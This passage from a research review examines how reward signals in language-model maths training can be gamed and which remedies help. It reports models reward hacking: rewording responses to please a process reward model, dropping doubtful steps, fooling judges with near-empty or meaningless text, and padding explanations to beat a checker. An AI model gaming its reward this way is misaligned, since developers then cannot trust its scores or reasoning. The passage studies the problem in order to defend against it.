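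Others attribute the gains from random rewards to contamination. The model had almost certainly seen many of the MATH-500 problems before, and they argue that these rewards helped it retrieve what it had memorised. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

A third group attributes the gain to the strength of the model. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a useful signal, and they also find gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. A habit or leak specific to Qwen would not easily explain the gains in those other models.

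Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The explanations are compatible, and better formatting may also contribute. When Shao and colleagues rewarded this model just for boxing an answer, they got about half the gain they got from rewarding correct answers.

Whatever the cause, a reward that doesn't depend on the answer can't select for sound reasoning, so a higher score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a model learned to reason from the reward. Ding and colleagues found a constant share of flawed reasoning in this same model, and its accuracy may have risen partly for reasons unrelated to the quality of its reasoning. The verified gains on the 2025 AIME are better evidence because the base model could not have memorised those problems, but they come from another Qwen model. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and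 Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use Qwen, so it is hard to know how far these results apply to other models.

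## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

An outcome reward gives the same score to sound and flawed solutions that reach the right answer. To score them differently, a developer needs another language model to read the working, because training produces too many solutions for people to read. This second model makes mistakes, which the model being trained may learn to exploit. Wrong answers that pass a checker need different remedies, most of which cost less.

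### Marking the working with a rubric

Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a mark from 0 to 10 for the whole solution. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each training problem. They told it to avoid vague terms such as "rigor" and to choose criteria that fit any valid method and that a marker can check directly.

A rubric for the sum of the solutions of x² − 6x + 5 = 0 might give 1 point for stating a method, 6 for finding both solutions with correct algebra, and 3 for adding them and stating the answer. The false factorisation (x − 2)(x − 4) would lose most of the 6 points, even though it gives the correct sum, 6. Sound working with a wrong final answer of 5 would lose only some of the last 3 points, so a rubric can also reward good reasoning that an outcome reward penalises.

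Having Gemini mark every rollout would cost too much, so a 4-billion-parameter model learned to imitate its marks. This scorer's own reward during training was

1 − |its mark − Gemini's mark| / 10

People checked 1,320 of Gemini's marks and judged 19 of them too high or too low. The scorer is less reliable, and 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were flawed. Its F1 score for detecting flawed positives was 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a general model of the same size given only a list of common flaws, and 0.38 for an existing process reward model.

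Mang and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems, one with each reward.

| Measure | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1,024, AIME 2024 | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Verified pass@1,024, AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors irrelevant to the outcome | 67 | 118 |
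| Flawed share of correct answers, according to people | 152 of 403 (37.7%) | 153 of 457 (33.5%) |

The verified score rose by about 11 of the 30 AIME problems, but the human readings in the last row show a much smaller change. The rubric-trained model gave more sound solutions (304 instead of 251) and about as many flawed ones, and the difference between the two models' shares of flawed solutions could be due to chance. The two results are compatible because a problem counts as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts is sound.

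The error counts come from Gemini and exclude every solution it gave full marks, because a rubric reward couldn't have corrected those. The 71% fall in miracle steps therefore covers only those a rubric can catch. Errors irrelevant to the outcome became more common, probably because the model now writes longer derivations, with more opportunities for mistakes. The trade-off seems worthwhile, since a mistake in a complete argument is easier to repair than an unjustified jump.

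Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the marks that trained the scorer and graded the results, so it might favour solutions that follow its own criteria. To test this, Mang and colleagues compared its grades with human grades for each model separately. Gemini wrongly flagged 17% of the rubric-trained model's sound solutions and 16% of the outcome-trained model's. It missed 1 of 153 flawed solutions from the rubric-trained model and 8 of 152 from the outcome-trained model, so any bias in what it missed helped the outcome-trained model. But the comparison used four responses per question, and a verified score at 1,024 attempts can depend on solutions that such a small sample would rarely include.

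Writing a rubric takes one call to Gemini per problem, whereas having Gemini score every step of about ten solutions would take around 200 calls. But the method covers only problems the rubric writer can solve. Mang and colleagues dropped about 1,000 of their 10,000 problems because Gemini got the answer wrong. They also can't say how much of the gain comes from the rubrics and how much from having a stronger model as teacher.

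The scorer stays fixed while the model it marks keeps changing, so it may give too little credit to unfamiliar but valid arguments, or the model may learn to exploit its errors. Gupta and Joshi describe the second outcome in medicine. When a weak judge applied the rubric, the answers failed to meet 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% later. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

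### Deducting from flawed successes

Ding and colleagues keep the outcome reward and subtract from it. Their training method, FAPO, uses a detector to look for flaws in solutions with right answers, and then gives

- 1 for a right answer with no detected flaw
- 1 − λ for a right answer with a detected flaw
- −1 for a wrong answer

The default λ is 1, so a flawed success gets a reward of 0. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so whether training encourages a flawed success depends on the rest of the group. With λ = 1, that mean is the share of sound successes minus the share of wrong answers. The table shows two groups of eight rollouts for the quadratic.

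| Group | Flawed success, outcome reward | Flawed success, FAPO | Sound success, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sound, 1 flawed, 5 wrong | +1.29 | +0.44 | +1.60 |
| 5 sound, 1 flawed, 2 wrong | +0.58 | −0.44 | +0.73 |

While wrong answers outnumber sound ones, the flawed solution still gets some encouragement. Ding and colleagues want this because a weak model has few sound successes to learn from. Once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers, the same reward of 0 discourages the flawed one. In general the change comes when

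sound successes / wrong answers = 2/λ − 1

The deduction also works when all eight answers are right and an outcome reward therefore gives no signal. If one of those solutions is flawed, FAPO gives it an advantage of −2.65.

Ding and colleagues trained their detector to identify the first faulty step in a solution, because a detector that only judges whether a solution is flawed can often be right by guessing. The further its choice is from the labelled step, the more reward it loses, up to one point. They used Qwen3-32B to label 85,000 solutions with correct answers, running it three times on each solution and keeping only consistent results for the training set. The detector has 4 billion parameters and an F1 score of 89.4%, slightly above the 87.8% of the much larger Qwen3-32B.

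Training Qwen2.5-32B with a deduction based on the detector gave an average accuracy of 54.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 51.0% for the same training without the deduction. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.4%, and the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning fell from 15.5% to 7.1%. On GPQA's multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easiest, that share fell only from 45.7% to 42.0%.

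Those shares are based on judgments by Qwen3-32B, whose labels had also trained the detector, so the model had learned to avoid the flaws that this judge reports. People found flaws in 9 of 60 correct answers across three benchmarks, compared with 15 of 60 without the deduction. This suggests that the deduction helps, but the sample is too small to confirm it.

Tolerating early flaws may matter less than the argument for it suggests. Ding and colleagues varied the point at which flawed successes begin to lose out, using a 7-billion-parameter model. With no deduction it scored 32.1. It scored 34.6 when the change came at two sound solutions for each wrong answer, 36.8 at one for one, and 39.6 at one for two. The harshest of the three settings did best. (By the formula, these settings correspond to λ = 2/3, 1 and 4/3. The published table lists other values for the first and last.)

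FAPO adds less than 20% to training time, but it introduces a new weakness, because its detector can flag sound solutions as flawed. If the detector's test set has the same mix of flawed and sound solutions as ProcessBench, the detector wrongly flags about 6% of the sound ones. If its errors are independent, about 38% of groups of eight sound solutions would contain at least one false flag, and a lone flagged solution would get an advantage of −2.65. Late in training, when all-sound groups are common, more of the training signal could come from the detector's mistakes.

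### Rewarding individual steps

Process reward models are older than either method. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that feedback on steps and feedback on final answers gave similar accuracy on GSM8K, but that step feedback, or a reward model that approximated it, reduced reasoning errors. Among solutions with right answers, 3.4% from their best system contained reasoning errors, compared with 14.0% in earlier work. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a process reward model on 800,000 human labels and used it to pick one solution from many. The solutions it picked were right for 78% of a sample of MATH problems. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of those labels are wrong.

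Picking among finished solutions is safer than training on the scores, because the model that wrote the solutions can't adapt to the scorer. Gupta and Joshi report that a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when a process reward model supplied its reward. In another experiment they describe, rewording a model's responses removed 43% of the reward it had gained, so much of the gain had come from wording that scored well. This scorer had withstood deliberate attacks before training, but that didn't guarantee it would be reliable during training.

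Ding and colleagues saw a different exploit when they rewarded the proportion of correct steps before the first detected error. Under this reward, a ten-step solution that first goes wrong at step 8 scores 0.7. If the model leaves out the doubtful step and jumps to the answer, it scores 1 as long as the detector doesn't flag the gap. In their run, the model learned to write only the steps it was most confident of. Accuracy improved at first and then stalled.

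One safer design uses the process reward model only when every rollout in a group has the wrong answer. GRPO would otherwise get no training signal from that group, so even a rough ranking of the attempts may help. Gupta and Joshi report that this design avoided the exploitation. But it does nothing about right answers reached through flawed reasoning, because the process reward model is never applied to rollouts with right answers.

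FAPO protects against a fooled detector differently, by using the detector only to lower the reward for right answers. Fooling it therefore cannot raise the reward for a wrong answer, and a right answer with undetected flaws gets the ordinary outcome reward. But when a rubric score replaces the outcome reward, a persuasive wrong solution can earn points.

### Graders trained on proofs

Proof problems have no final answer to check, so the reward depends entirely on the grader. DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, is the best-known attempt to build such a grader. Its developers trained a grader to list the faults in a proof and score it. A grader rewarded only for the right score can invent a fault in a bad proof and still be rewarded, so a second model checked whether the listed faults were real. The developers then used the grader to train the model that writes the proofs,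 and rewarded that model for assessing its own proofs honestly.

DeepSeekMath-V2 reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam. It used a large amount of computation on each problem to write, check and revise many proofs, so the scores don't isolate what the grader contributed during training.

Kong and colleagues used a similar idea for their 2026 grader. The reward compares both the grader's verdict and its criticism with an expert's assessment of the same proof. Checking the criticism matters even for the strongest models. Across the eleven general-purpose judges they tested, the average share of invalid proofs rejected fell by 12.3 percentage points when the judge also had to identify what was wrong.

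Kong and colleagues' experts mostly annotated difficult proofs that contained errors. A grader trained only on those could have learned to reject everything, so the team added about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired by following the experts' suggestions. On a held-out set, the grader's verdicts scored 82.1 on a measure that balances accepting valid proofs against rejecting invalid ones, substantially better than GPT-5.5's.

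Reaching this accuracy takes a lot of computation, because each proof needs eight runs of a grader built on a 35-billion-parameter model. It also requires the expert annotations. Kong and colleagues built the grader to score a benchmark, so its accuracy there is weak evidence of how reliably it would grade a model trained to earn high scores from it.

### Repairing the check on the final answer

To catch correct answers that a rule-based checker rejects, Xu and colleagues send each rejected answer to TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that judges it against the problem and the reference answer. They trained TinyV on 159,000 examples, half of them correct answers and half wrong. Using it adds 6% to the cost of training the model that produces the answers.

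| Model and checker | Hard-to-verify problems | Average of MATH, AMC and OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules alone | 58.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.7% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules alone | 62.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.1% | 56.9% |

Most of the gain is on 250 problems that Xu and colleagues selected because their answers are hard for rules to verify. The training problems were also ones on which the rules had made mistakes. The rule-based checker scored the answers on the other benchmarks, which may hide part of the improvement there.

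TinyV can only turn a rejection into an acceptance, so any wrong answer it accepts is a new false accept. Gupta and Joshi note that the rate of these errors is unreported. Huang and colleagues placed a fine-tuned judge of TinyV's size behind a rule-based checker, and their model learned to satisfy the judge with meaningless text. TinyV is less exposed to this because it doesn't read the whole response, but a model could still learn which wrong answers it accepts.

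A developer who knows how often the checker errs can instead correct the training update. Cai and colleagues estimated the rate of false rejects by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small judge, then adjusted the update to compensate. Gupta and Joshi report that this kind of correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the experimenters created false rejects that depended on format, and by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. The correction fails when wrong reference answers match the model's own mistakes, and in that case the only remedy that worked was rechecking the references.

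Judges that accept empty responses need a different repair. Li and colleagues searched for responses that fooled their judge and fine-tuned it to reject them. Over ten training runs on MATH problems, the average number of false accepts fell from 655 to 42, and the median fell from 168 to 40. Across MATH and GSM8K, the fine-tuned judge prevented all eight collapses. But when Li and colleagues searched again, they found new responses that fooled the fine-tuned judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

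Zhao and colleagues trained a judge on truncated responses labelled as wrong, which lowered its acceptance rate for near-empty responses to about 0.1%. They tested the judge only on a fixed set of responses, not against a model searching for new ones.

Replacing the faulty checker with a correct one at some steps also helps. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a correct checker at every tenth step turned a permanent plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse took a correct checker at every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the trigger. A developer who can run a correct checker that often might as well use it at every step.

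### Predicting which checkers will be exploited

All these remedies would be easier to judge if a program could measure exactly how sound a piece of reasoning is, but no program can do this for ordinary written mathematics. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where it is possible, in which a model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, and only 124,416 combinations exist, so a program can work out exactly which features determine each decision.

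The exact reward combines two measures of an explanation: how many of its cited features matter, and how much of a sufficient reason it includes. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with this reward and with several degraded versions of it. They also scored every rollout with the exact reward, whichever version was used for training.

Each checker's selection error, measured before training, is how often it ranks the worse of two explanations higher, with a tie counting as half an error. The model's true score started at 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

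| What the checker rewards | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and complete reasons (exact) | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| The right decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Cited features that suffice for the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Completeness only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Exact reward, with 15% of features misread at random | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |

The model exploited the sufficiency checker by citing irrelevant features, which the checker did not penalize. In one run, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6 out of ten. In the other, the checker's final score was 0.94, while the true score had fallen to 0.667. The checker that rewarded only the decision provided no training signal in 137 of the 150 updates, because nearly every rollout had the right decision and so the rewards were equal.

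A high selection error alone doesn't mean that a model will exploit the checker. The damage also depended on how many updates carried a signal and on whether the checker scored explanations too high or too low. For the same amount of misranking, checkers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. A judge model that ranked explanations nearly correctly did no measurable harm, and the final true score was 0.865.

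Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other software, models and settings. The sufficiency checker caused some loss in all ten runs, and in seven the loss was more than twice its standard error. But the losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and five attempts to explain the difference failed. Developers can therefore use a probe before training to flag a bad checker, but they can't yet use it to predict how much damage the checker will do.

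The task isn't mathematics, and the models were small, but the method could carry over. A developer could collect pairs of solutions in which people have marked one as better, and count how often the reward scores the worse one higher. An outcome reward gives two right answers the same score even when one is sound and the other flawed, so its selection error on such pairs is 0.5. The padding result also suggests that if a rubric gives points for including the required steps and takes none away for false ones, a model can gain by writing more.

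### Remedies for each route

The table gives the closest result from training for each way of earning the reward without sound mathematics.

| Route | Remedy tested in training | Result | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | FAPO's deduction | Flawed share on GPQA from 45.7% to 42.0% | Most of the flaws remain |
| Errors that cancel | None reported separately | | |
| Errors that leave the answer intact | Rubric reward | Count rose from 67 to 118 | Longer solutions contain more slips |
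| Recalled answer after an unsupported jump | Rubric reward | Miracle steps from 175 to 50 | The count leaves out flaws the rubric can't see |
| Recalled answer with valid working | None | | The text contains no error to find |
| Length bias in GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Shorter wrong answers, same accuracy | Doesn't address soundness |
| Wrong answer accepted by rules | Renaming check, in logic puzzles | Gap between the two scores stayed near zero | Specific to that task |
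| Wrong answer accepted by a judge | Hardened judge | Average false accepts from 655 to 42 | New exploits still work |
| Proof of a faulty formal statement | None | | Someone has to check the statement |

Developers can also remove guessable problems before training and make the answer extractor stricter. Both take little effort, but neither helps when a wrong derivation reaches the right answer.

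Rubrics and flaw detectors should be able to catch cancelling errors, because each false step is visible in the text. The published results group those errors into broader categories, so it isn't clear how often these methods catch them. Developers could change the numbers in each training problem to counter recalled answers with valid working, but Cheng and colleagues used their new versions to test models, not to train them.

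There is also little evidence for the defences against exploited checkers. Gupta and Joshi count only seven studies that tested such a defence during training, each on one task or a few models. They found no remedy that handles random, systematic and exploitable errors together, so a developer who needs protection from all three has to combine methods that researchers have mostly tested separately.
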